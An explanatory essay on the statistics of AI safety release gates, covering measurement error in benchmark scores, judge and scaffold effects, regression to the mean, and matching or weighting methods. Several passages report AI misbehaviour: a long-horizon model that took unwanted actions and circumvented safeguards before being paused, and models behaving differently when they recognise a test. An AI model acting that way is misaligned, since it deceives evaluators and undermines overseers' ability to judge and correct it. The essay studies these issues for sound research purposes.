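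Neither company publishes weights for these kinds of evidence, and fixed weights probably don't exist. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like".

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the policy's first version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that scheme, and Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*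 (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its own framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. An analyst who pools models from 2025 and 2026 is therefore combining models judged under several sets of rules, and a score that would have stopped a model under one set might not have under the next.

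A single model can also face several gates. Before letting its own staff use Astra widely, OpenAI introduced an initial period of restricted use and "blocking" alignment evaluations, which can stop a model from moving to the next stage. The system card describes these steps but gives no pass mark. Outsiders also can't learn from a public system card how many other candidates failed at such an internal stage. The withheld models they hear about are likely to be the famous ones, which may be a poor guide to the rest.

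Insiders are better placed to find this out. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and to discussing in later reports how it decided to deploy certain models internally between reports. But it publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, and expects to analyze similar models together, so even a complete set would not provide a separate row of data for each decision.

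### Two models held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, not because of poor safety training. By Anthropic's measures, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model the company had trained up to then. But Anthropic also thought it posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong.

If an analyst codes Mythos Preview as "withheld" and compares it with Anthropic's released models, the withheld group has the higher safety scores, the reverse of the usual expectation. Matching on those scores wouldn't fix the comparison, because Mythos Preview was withheld for its capabilities. Matching on capability wouldn't have worked in April either, if no generally released model could do what Mythos Preview could. The case is therefore nearly useless for estimating the effect of safety training,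 though it is informative about release policy.

The severe incidents that Anthropic recorded during internal use involved versions of Mythos from before the last rounds of training. Pairing those incidents with the final model's scores would combine one checkpoint's behavior with another checkpoint's test results.

The other case is closer to remedial training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, then paused it after the model took unwanted actions of a kind that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added monitoring and more control for users before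 restoring limited access. When it described the episode in July, several weeks after access had resumed, it had seen no further serious circumvention of its safeguards.

The alignment training came at the same time as new monitoring and new controls, and any of these could have reduced the trouble, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the training contributed. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, but that test of the safeguards doesn't isolate the training's effect either. Several weeks of limited use is also a short record for rare events.

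The more general problem is that no evaluation score triggered the pause. Suppose a second model had the same scores before deployment but behaved well in internal use, so it was never retrained. Matching on the scores would pair the two models. But OpenAI retrained the first because its staff had seen it misbehave, and without retraining it would probably have caused more incidents than the second. The comparison would therefore make the extra training look less effective than it was, perhaps even harmful. Outsiders know about this confounder only because OpenAI wrote about it.

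### Three types of gate

The simplest gate for an analyst to handle depends only on a recorded score and on chance or unrelated factors. The committee in the forty-candidate example uses such a gate, because neither a launch date nor a shortage of computing time makes a model more or less dangerous. Among models with the same recorded score, chance or unrelated factors then determine which ones got the treatment, so the analyst can match on that score.

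With a fixed cut-off, a model's score alone determines whether it is released. The marketing assistant's gate works much like this for builds that meet every target or fail one badly, but it has five cut-offs, and engineers decide the cases in between. Under a strict cut-off, no released model has the same observed score as a withheld one, so the analyst has to compare models just above the cut-off with models just below it. If the developer retests failed models until they pass, a recorded score may also be high only by chance, because it is the best of several.

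In the remaining type, people make a judgement that draws partly on unrecorded evidence. Based on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, their major decisions are of this type. People consider the scores along with monitoring reports, expert opinion and the benefits of a release. Matching on the recorded scores therefore leaves a bias of unknown size.

A data set can reveal a strict cut-off, because the share of models released jumps from none to all at a particular score. It cannot show whether models with similar scores were treated differently by chance or because of the committee's judgement. In the forty-candidate example, two of the ten upper-middle scorers got remedial training. If they got it only because spare computing time happened to be available, they are like the other eight, and the matched comparison of 40 incidents per 100,000 conversations with 50 is right. But suppose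 the committee picked them because a tester had raised an alarm, and they would have caused 70 incidents without the training but cause 60 with it. The scores and decisions in the data set are the same, but the matched comparison now shows the training adding 10 incidents when it prevented 10.

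## Measuring the error in a safety score

Once an analyst knows which score a release committee used, they need to find out how much of it was due to chance. Published results seldom show this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates, typically without a confidence interval. The analyst therefore has to work out the error from the design of the test, or run the test again.

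### Sampling prompts and answers

Suppose a candidate model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 500 prompts, a failure rate of 2%. If the prompts are independent draws from a large pool and the model answers each one once, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points.

The 95% interval is therefore roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. A second candidate that fails on 15 prompts has a rate of 3%, but the 1-point difference between the two is about equal to its standard error.

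Giving both candidates the same prompts makes a difference between them easier to detect, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the analyst treats their scores as unrelated, the scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

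Independence is a strong assumption because test writers often produce many variants of one template. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 50 templates with ten variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.2 points.

The standard error of 0.63 points combines two sources of error that Wang separates: the choice of prompts and the randomness in the answers. Suppose two models each fail 2% of the time. Model A always fails on the same ten prompts and never on the other 490, while model B has a 2% chance of failing on any prompt. If the developer runs the same 500 prompts again, A's rate is exactly 2% again, while B's has a standard error of 0.63 points. If the developer draws 500 new prompts, both rates have that standard error. An analyst who only reran the old prompts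 would conclude that A's score has no error.

That conclusion is true of those 500 prompts but not of similar prompts in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

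Randomness in the answers can add substantial error to a safety score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a safety test that scores models from 0 to 100. For safe models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The 0.9 figure is weak evidence of precision, because nine of the ten runs are in both averages. With independent runs, that overlap alone would shrink the gap about ninefold, however noisy the test. The 8.3 figure implies that the ten-run average is typically nearly 3 points away from the average of endlessly many runs, which is the distance that matters.

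A model can still fail at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next word. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 answers per prompt from a small open model. About 5.5% were failures at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), found that models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates over many. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers may be correlated, for instance because of server conditions, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

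### The judge

Most safety tests use another AI model to judge whether an answer is unsafe, and a different judge might decide differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 answers that four models gave to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 29% came from how particular judges scored particular answers or how their scores changed with the wording of their instructions.

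The formula for the sampling error leaves out all of this. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the full one. If the same held for the candidate with a 2% failure rate, its full standard error would be between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points.

Adding prompts does not reduce the error from the choice of judge. Suppose that choice contributes a standard deviation of 1 point. With 500 prompts, the sampling error is 0.63 points and the total standard error is √(0.63² + 1²) = 1.18 points. With 5,000 prompts, the sampling error falls to 0.20, but the total is still 1.02. A developer that reported only the sampling error would appear to have made the test three times as precise. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three instruction wordings instead of one of each cuts the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

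A judge's strictness matters less when the same judge scores every candidate. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge. On one measure, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. If a developer used either judge throughout, this 0.075 difference would shift all scores together and not affect comparisons between candidates. Changing judges halfway through the year would introduce the difference as an error when comparing candidates scored before and after the change.

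A judge's mistakes can also hide part of a training effect. Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, the reported rate is 2.78%. If training halves the real rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 1.89%, a drop of about a third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers to estimate the judge's error rates, which the analyst can then use to correct the reported rate.

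### Format and software

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much a safety score depends on question format. In one experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the safety questions, the models scored higher in open-ended form, by 4.8 points for social bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A scoring rule graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

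Changing the question format shifted the models' scores by different amounts. A shift that was the same for every model would again do little harm. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57% in multiple-choice form and 60% in open-ended form, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42% to 75%. A gate that released only the better of the two would have released a different model depending on the format.

Gringras's main experiment measured how safety scores change with the software around a model, often called a scaffold. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds, one that lets the model reason in steps with simple tools and one that adds a critic, lowered the average score by less than a point. The third, which splits each question into smaller ones and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points,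 partly because the splitting usually removed the answer options before the model saw the smaller questions. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models on two of the benchmarks, but none of it for Llama 4.

The average again obscures opposite changes in the models' scores. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

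Some errors are bugs. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two scaffolds on a test of factual recall. The scoring program counted a capital letter standing alone as the model's choice, including the pronoun in answers that began "I can determine that...". Rerunning the test would have repeated this mistake every time, but fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

### Which candidates change places

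Errors that change the order of the candidates matter most for a release decision. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five benchmarks into prompts and scorers (the judge with its instructions and scale) and ran all 25 combinations of prompts and scorers on 13 open models. Every scorer graded the same answers, so randomness in the models did not cause the differences between scorers.

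The share of answers marked unsafe had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Some scorers are also stricter than others. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked nearly all the answers unsafe, while another marked about 12% of them unsafe.

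Ranking the models removes such differences in strictness, but the ranks were least stable in the middle. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models that had been altered to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe. One finance model in the middle moved across nine places. Extreme models like the altered ones are easy to rank, but a matched comparison gets its information from the models in the middle, whose order depends most on the choice of test.

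### Estimating reliability from repeated tests

Suppose a developer tests all its candidates twice and the errors in the two rounds are independent. The two sets of scores then share only the true scores, so their correlation equals the reliability. In the running example, the scores in each round have a variance of 2 and the covariance between rounds is 1, so the correlation is 1/2.

The analyst can also subtract each candidate's second score from its first. The true score cancels, so the error variance is half the variance of the differences. Here the differences have a variance of 2, so the error variance is 1. Averaging scores over several rounds reduces the error variance and raises the reliability to 2/3 with two rounds and 0.8 with four.

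All of this depends on what counts as a repeat:

| What changes between the two tests | Error that the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the run | Randomness in the answers and in the judge |
| The prompts as well | Also the choice of prompts |
| The judge as well | Also disagreement between judges |
| The format and software as well | Also their effects on particular models |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates the difference with simulated data, in which AI models rate the language of foreign learners. Rerunning one model with one prompt gave a consistency of 0.93. Reliability fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and between rating models also counted as error.

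Which of the two numbers is correct depends on how the analyst defines the true score. The true score is the average over endless repeats, so its meaning depends on what is repeated. A model's good luck with particular prompts is part of its true score if every repeat uses those prompts, but is error if the prompts vary. An analyst who wants to predict incidents will usually prefer to let the prompts vary, because the public doesn't restrict itself to the developer's prompts.

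Gringras defined reliability very broadly, as whether a model's safety score relative to other models would hold up under different benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimated reliability of the combined score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate was low largely because different models did well on different benchmarks.

The interval is so wide because the calculation included only five models. Tens of thousands of evaluations can measure each model's failure rate closely, but the sample size for estimating reliability is the number of models. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and including a sixth model with incomplete data gave 0.37. Gringras concludes that a single combined score is not a sound basis for a release decision. A company that uses the same benchmarks and software for every candidate faces fewer sources of error, so the estimate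 of 0.251 may not apply to its test. Forty candidates would narrow the interval, but a test-retest correlation of 0.5 would still have a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.70.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because it is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from true differences between them. With an error variance of 1, reliability is 0.8 for a varied group whose true scores have a variance of 4, but only 0.2 on the same test for near-identical checkpoints whose true scores have a variance of 0.25. A reliability estimated on models from many companies will therefore probably be too high for one developer's candidates.

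An outsider who can retest only released models faces a similar problem. If the developer in the running example released every candidate that scored above 0, the correlation between the original scores and the retests would be 0.33 among released models, compared with 0.5 among all candidates. Retesting the released models twice and using only the new scores would still give the correct error variance of 1. An error variance is therefore safer to borrow from another group of models than a reliability is, but it can still change with the failure rate. On 500 prompts, the sampling error is 0.63 percentage points at a failure rate of 2% and 1.34 at 10%.

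### Regression to the mean

Suppose candidates average 90 on a safety test with a reliability of 0.6, and one of them scores 80. Its expected score on a retest is

90 + 0.6 × (80 − 90) = 84.

The candidate should gain 4 points on a retest even without training, just as the low scorers in the running example rose because their bad luck did not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. High scores tend to fall on a retest because good luck does not carry over either. A model that scored 95 should fall to 93 on average, so a developer that retests its released models may think they have become less safe.

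Suppose the developer gives the candidate remedial training and it then scores 87. The score rose by 7 points, but the best estimate of the training's contribution is 3, because the candidate would be expected to score 84 on a retest without training. A result from one model is weak evidence even for that 3-point effect. If observed scores have a standard deviation of 5, retests of untrained candidates that scored 80 will vary around 84 with a standard deviation of 4, so quite a few would reach 87 by chance. If the developer trained 25 candidates that had scored 80, the standard error of their average retest score would be 0.8 points, and an average of 87 would be hard to explain without the training.

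The reliability used in the calculation should match the retest. If the developer reuses the same prompts and judge, luck with those prompts carries over, and a reliability of about 0.93 may be appropriate. A model that scored 80 when the mean is 90 would then be expected to score 80.7 on the retest. With new prompts and a new judge, a reliability of about 0.74 gives 82.6. The estimate should also use the mean for the model's own type. If coding agents average 85 and chat models 95, the estimate for a coding agent that scored 80 should move toward 85, and the estimate for a chat model with the same score should move toward 95. The straight-line formula is less accurate near the top of the scale, where good luck can add little to a score of 99.

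A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by retesting some low-scoring candidates before training them, or by leaving a few untrained and retesting them alongside the rest. Repeated testing without such a comparison can be misleading. Suppose the gate requires a score of 88 and scores are normally distributed. An unchanged candidate that first scored 80 has a 16% chance of passing one retest, but about a 45% chance of passing at least one of five.

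### Error that differs by treatment

The errors that cause regression to the mean affect trained and untrained models alike. Training can also raise test scores by more than it improves behavior in deployment. Statisticians call this differential error because it depends on the treatment. It recurs in every run, so it is part of the true score and counts as an error only when the score is used to measure behavior in deployment.

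In the earlier case, training adds 1 to the true score but only 0.4 to safety in deployment. Averaging a hundred runs of the test reduces the standard deviation of the random error from 1 to 0.1, but the average gain in score is still 1. Reliability doesn't reveal this gap either, and can increase because of it. If half the candidates get a boost of 1 that doesn't make them safer in deployment, the variance of true scores rises from 1 to 1.25, and the reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

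One cause is training on prompts that resemble the test. A developer might write remedial examples after reading the prompts on which a candidate failed, or the model's training data might include the test itself. NIST began a testing program in July 2026 that keeps its data sets hidden from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Training can also change the style of a model's answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that some scorers mark a refusal as unsafe if it includes an explanation, so training that made refusals shorter could raise the score without preventing any harm.

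Another cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It distorts a score only if the model behaves differently as a result, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models. The models complied 13.2% of the time on average when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, versus 18.0% without the remark. Compliance was slightly lower still, at 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real, so the models may have been reacting to any sign that the request was serious rather than behaving better because they were being graded.

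*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. So a model's awareness of being tested can affect its safety score, though these experiments don't show how large this effect is in an ordinary evaluation.

Training itself may make models better at recognizing tests, which is a worry for the analyst. Nayan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their ability to tell test transcripts from real ones more than increasing their size did. But much of this ability came from recognizing the format of a benchmark. Two of the better models fell to about chance when the format no longer revealed which transcripts were tests.

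Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. In the smaller version, written signs that it was aware of being tested appeared in 0.5% of the base model's answers and 3.7% after it was trained on example answers. Both rates are low, and the training was not specifically for safety. But Heidari and colleagues also found almost no relation, prompt by prompt, between such remarks and the signal of awareness inside the model. An analyst therefore can't correct a score by discarding the answers that mention a test, because what a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognized.

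The problem has already affected assessments of leading models. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and also showed significantly more awareness of being tested. The improvement may be entirely real, but running the same tests more times couldn't show whether it is.

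A different kind of test might show how much of a score gain comes from familiarity with the test. Suppose remedial training raises scores by 5 points on familiar prompts but by only 2 on hidden prompts of the same difficulty. The 3-point difference probably reflects familiarity. Hidden prompts can still look like a test, so detecting the effect of awareness requires material closer to real use. One example is the replayed conversations of Williams and colleagues, in which models showed about as much awareness of being tested as in ordinary traffic.

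Remedial training can distort the retest score but not the first score, because the first test comes before the training. A comparison based on first scores therefore avoids this distortion, but those scores can still contain differential error. If some candidates trained on test-like prompts before their first evaluation, two models with the same score may differ in how safely they behave with the public.

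## Deciding whether to match on observed or true scores

Whether to match on observed or true scores depends on the gate, and the amount of error in the score doesn't settle it alone. Suppose the treatment is remedial training, and the analyst wants to compare trained candidates with untrained ones that were equally safe beforehand. The analyst can match candidates on the observed score W, which the release committee saw, or estimate each candidate's true score X and match on that. The noise in a test doesn't usually cause incidents, which is a reason to match on the true score, and for some gates that is the better choice. For others, the observed score is the right choice even if half its variance is noise, and correcting for the noise makes the estimate worse.

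### When the gate used only the recorded score

The committee in the forty-candidate example based its decisions on the safety score, a launch date and the available computing time. Let V stand for the launch date and computing time together, and suppose V is unrelated to how safe a model is. Let A be 1 for a model that got remedial training and 0 for one that didn't.

Now look only at candidates with an observed score of −1. They all have the same W, so only V can explain why some of them got the training and others didn't. V is unrelated to their true scores and to the incidents they would cause with or without training, so the treatment is unrelated to these things too:

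P(A = 1 | W, X, Y(0), Y(1)) = P(A = 1 | W).

Matching on W therefore removes the confounding. It also balances the true score X, because if X doesn't help to predict the treatment at a given W, it has the same distribution among the trained and untrained models at that W. In the running example, candidates that scored −1 have true scores with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1/2, whether or not they were trained. Noise lowered both groups' scores by the same amount on average, so regression to the mean raises both equally on a retest. The true scores of the two models in a pair can still differ, and in the running example the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Balancing estimated true scores as well may make the result more precise.

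This proof does not depend on the scores' reliability. If the reliability were 0.1, the true scores of matched models would be more scattered, but equally scattered in both groups. Rubin (1977), in *Assignment to Treatment Group on the Basis of a Covariate*, proved the result for studies such as one that assigns children to a reading program by their reading test scores. The analyst should record the variable that decided the assignment, estimate the average outcome at each value of it in both groups, and average the differences. Rubin warns that adjusting the scores for their unreliability is generally wrong, however unreliable they are. The proof fails if another variable also affected the assignment, because the treated children with a given score are then no longer a random sample of all children with that score.

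A dispute about American education programs shows how much this choice can affect an estimate. In 1970 Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher argued that the usual statistical adjustments made programs for disadvantaged children look harmful, because the children in them were less able than the comparison group. Goldberger (1972) tested the argument in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, using a model in which the program has no effect. Each pupil has a true ability, and the tests before and after the program measure it with error. The analyst regresses the second test on the first test and on participation.

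If the program takes every pupil whose true ability is below average, Campbell and Erlebacher are right. With a true-score variance of 1 and a reliability of 1/2, Goldberger's formula gives the useless program an apparent effect of −1.17. But if the program takes every pupil whose first test score is below average, the apparent effect is zero. The participants are still less able than the other pupils, by 1.13 points on average, but the first test alone decided who participated. Once the regression accounts for that test, participation adds no information about ability.

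### When matching on the observed score leaves a gap

Nguyen and Stuart warn that balancing a noisy measure can leave the true variable unbalanced, a warning common in papers on propensity scores. Wasserman and colleagues repeat it. They cite, among others, a simulation study by Rodriguez de Gil, Bellara and colleagues (2015), *How do Propensity Score Methods Measure up*, which found that even low levels of error caused substantial bias with all seven propensity score methods tested.

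The warning applies when treatment depends on the true variable and the measurement is taken separately, so it doesn't contradict the proof. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug based on how ill a patient really is, while the researcher has only the patient's questionnaire answers. Hong, Aaby and colleagues (2017) make this distinction in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates*, and expect no bias when the observed scores themselves decided who joined a program. Wasserman and colleagues likewise note that the errors in their own study influenced which schools took part, so the standard corrections don't apply.

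The decision to release an AI model can resemble the doctor's decision if the committee had unrecorded evidence of the model's true safety, such as reports from staff who had used it. It can also resemble the doctor's decision if the analyst has a different score from the one the committee used, perhaps from a later test of the same checkpoint.

Suppose true scores before training are normal within each group with the same variance, and average m₁ for models that are later trained and m₀ for models that are not. Suppose the error is also normal and, given the true score, unrelated to the treatment. Let r be the reliability within each group. As in the calculation for a score taken after training, each model's expected true score is pulled toward its own group's average, so trained and untrained models with the same observed score still differ by (1 − r)(m₁ − m₀) in expected true score. This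 difference is bias here, whereas for a score taken after training it was part of the effect that the analyst wanted to keep. If the group averages differ by 1 point and r is 0.5, matching on the observed score W leaves a difference of half a point.

For example, suppose the trained models started out 1 point less safe, and the training then adds 1 point. A comparison without matching gives an effect of 0, matching on W gives 0.5, and only balancing the true score gives 1.

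Weighting has the same problem. *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (Wen and Yan, 2024) studies methods that reweight the untreated group until its average observed scores equal those of the treated group. With normally distributed errors, the remaining gap in the true score is the error variance times the coefficient that the method gives to the observed score. In the example above, the coefficient is 1/2 and the error variance is 1, so the remaining gap is again 0.5.

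The formula uses the reliability within each group, which can be much lower than the reliability across all candidates. In Goldberger's case of selection on true ability, the overall reliability is 1/2. But each group covers only half the range of ability, so the within-group reliability is 0.27. The regression therefore leaves 73% of the 1.60-point gap between the groups, which appears as an effect of −1.17.

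A slightly more general formula covers committees that used both the recorded score and something else. Let b be the slope of the line that predicts X from W within a group. After a straight-line adjustment for W, the remaining gap is

(gap in X) − b × (gap in W).

The table applies this to four committees in the running example, each of which sends the worse-looking half of its candidates for remedial training.

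| What the committee went by | Gap in true score before adjustment | Gap left after adjusting for the recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded score | 1.13 | 0 |
| The recorded score and an equally noisy private report, with equal weight | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| A different run of the same test | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| The true score itself | 1.60 | 1.17 |

No committee can see a true score, so the last row is only a limit. The second row is the worrying one, because it resembles the decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. A private report no better than the test is enough to leave nearly half of the gap. (The zero in the top row depends on the straight line being right, since a strict cut-off leaves no overlap in the recorded score.)

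The formula is only approximate for exact matching when the groups aren't normally distributed. For example, if selection is on the true score with a cut-off at 0, the gap between matched models is 1.13 at an observed score of 0 and 1.43 at an observed score of 2.

In these examples the remaining gap always makes the training look worse than it is. Battistin and Chesher (2009), in *Treatment Effect Estimation with Covariate Measurement Error*, trace the straight-line formula for the bias to William Cochran and Donald Rubin in 1973, and show that with more complicated relationships the bias can go in either direction. They also show that when the error is small, the bias is roughly the error variance times a quantity that can be estimated from the noisy data. The analyst can therefore try several plausible variances and see how much the answer changes. This approximation may be poor at a reliability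 of 1/2, where the error varies as much as the true scores.

### When the error itself changes later incidents

So far we have assumed that a model's luck on the test doesn't affect its incidents. This could easily be false. Suppose the developer monitors low-scoring models more closely after release, and each point lower in the observed score leads to enough extra monitoring to prevent 4 incidents per 100,000 conversations.

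Suppose two models have a true score of 0, but one scored −1 through bad luck and got remedial training, while the other scored 1 through good luck and didn't. Even if the training has no effect, the trained model will cause 8 fewer incidents per 100,000 because its score was 2 points lower. An analyst who could match on the true score would wrongly attribute that reduction to the training. If monitoring mainly uncovered incidents that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

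The observed score is now a confounder in its own right, so the analyst must balance it. If the gate used only W and unrelated factors, balancing W is still enough, because the proof above holds even if the error later affects the outcome. If the gate also used other evidence of true safety, the analyst must balance both W and X. If the developer monitors a model closely because it was retrained, rather than because of its score, the monitoring is part of the treatment, and neither adjustment can separate its effect from that of the retraining.

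The chance selection of prompts can have a similar effect. A test might happen to include several prompts that expose one model's particular weakness. If the true score is defined as an average over many sets of prompts, that model's low score is partly error. But if users often send that kind of prompt, the error also predicts incidents.

### Strong and weak surrogacy

Statisticians express these differences as assumptions about surrogacy, meaning how far the observed score is merely a stand-in for the true one. Let Z be the other recorded variables, such as a model's size and type, and let ⊥ mean "is independent of". Nguyen and Stuart use two versions:

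- Strong surrogacy: W ⊥ (A, Y(0), Y(1)) given X and Z. Once the true score and the other variables are fixed, the observed score says nothing about who got the treatment or what the outcomes would be.
- Weak surrogacy: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) given X, Z and A. The observed score may have influenced the treatment, but it says nothing more about the outcomes.

The score that the committee acted on violates strong surrogacy, because random error in that score helped decide the model's treatment. The score can still satisfy weak surrogacy, unless a bad score also leads to closer monitoring. A rerun of the test that the committee never saw can satisfy strong surrogacy.

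Most standard corrections need strong surrogacy, so applying them to the committee's own score can bias an estimate that was unbiased. Suppose the gate used only W and unrelated factors to select half of the candidates for training, and these scored 1 point lower on average than the rest. Half of that gap is noise, so their true scores are only 0.5 lower. Errors-in-variables regression, a common method that corrects for a known error variance, treats the whole gap as a real difference in safety. If the training does nothing, this method estimates a gain of 0.67, while an ordinary regression on W correctly estimates zero.

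When a gate relies on both the score and private evidence, either regression could be closer to the truth, so the uncorrected one isn't the safer default. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2019), in *Impact Evaluation Using Analysis of Covariance With Error-Prone Covariates That Violate Surrogacy*, worked out the bias of both regressions when surrogacy fails and applied the results to estimates of teachers' effects in a large urban school system. They found evidence that the corrected regression may still be less biased when there is little data on pupils' earlier achievement.

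### Matching with a different score for each group

Suppose strong surrogacy holds and the analyst needs to balance X. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2016) proved in *Matching and Weighting With Functions of Error-Prone Covariates for Causal Inference* that in many common settings, including continuous scores with continuous errors, no single function of the observed variables, calculated the same way for every unit, is suitable for matching. In those settings, the analyst therefore cannot balance X by turning W into a better score and matching on that.

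For example, suppose the trained models had an average true score of −1 before training and the untrained models have an average of 0. Within each group, the variance of true scores is 1, and so is the error variance. At every observed score, the trained models were then 0.5 less safe on average before training than the untrained ones. Shrinking every score halfway to the overall mean doesn't help, because models with equal scores still have equal scores afterward, so the analyst gets the same pairs. Grouping scores into broad bands only makes the matches coarser.

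Lockwood and McCaffrey found that the analyst can sometimes succeed by calculating the score differently for treated and untreated units. Here, a trained model that scored 0 and an untrained model that scored −1 both have an expected true score of −0.5. So the analyst should match each trained model with an untrained one that scored one point lower. This fully balances the true scores, because their variance around their expected values is 1/2 in both groups.

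The pairs fail a balance check on the observed scores, which now differ by a full point. They would be the wrong pairs if the gate had used only W. Lockwood and McCaffrey also report a remedy they call counterintuitive, in which adding more error to selected scores makes them suitable for matching in some settings.

### Correcting the weights

Instead of matching, the analyst can weight each model by 1 divided by its probability of getting the treatment it received. A trained model that had a one-in-four chance of being trained gets a weight of 4, so it represents itself and three similar untrained models.

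These probabilities depend on the true score, and putting the observed score into the formula gives the wrong weights even on average. In the example above, with equal numbers in each group, a model with a true score of −0.5 has a 50% chance of remedial training, so its correct weight is 2. If it got the training and the analyst uses its observed score, the weight averages 2.65 over repeated tests. The formula contains an exponential, so a lucky score raises the weight by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

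McCaffrey, Lockwood and Setodji (2013), in *Inverse probability weighting with error-prone covariates*, corrected this. A weight based on the observed score gives an unbiased estimate if its average, for any given true score, equals the weight that the analyst would have used had the true score been known. When the probability of treatment follows a logistic regression on X and the error is normal, the correct formula for a trained model is

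weight = 1 + exp(−(β₀ + βW)) × exp(−β²τ²/2).

For an untrained model, the formula has no minus sign in front of β₀ + βW. Here β₀ and β are the intercept and slope of the logistic regression on the true score, and τ² is the error variance. In the example, β is −1 and τ² is 1, so the last factor is 0.61 and brings the average weight back from 2.65 to 2. The correction is equivalent to lowering the trained models' scores by half a point and raising the untrained models' scores by the same amount. This gives a trained model the same adjusted score as an untrained one that originally scored a point lower, as in the matched pairs.

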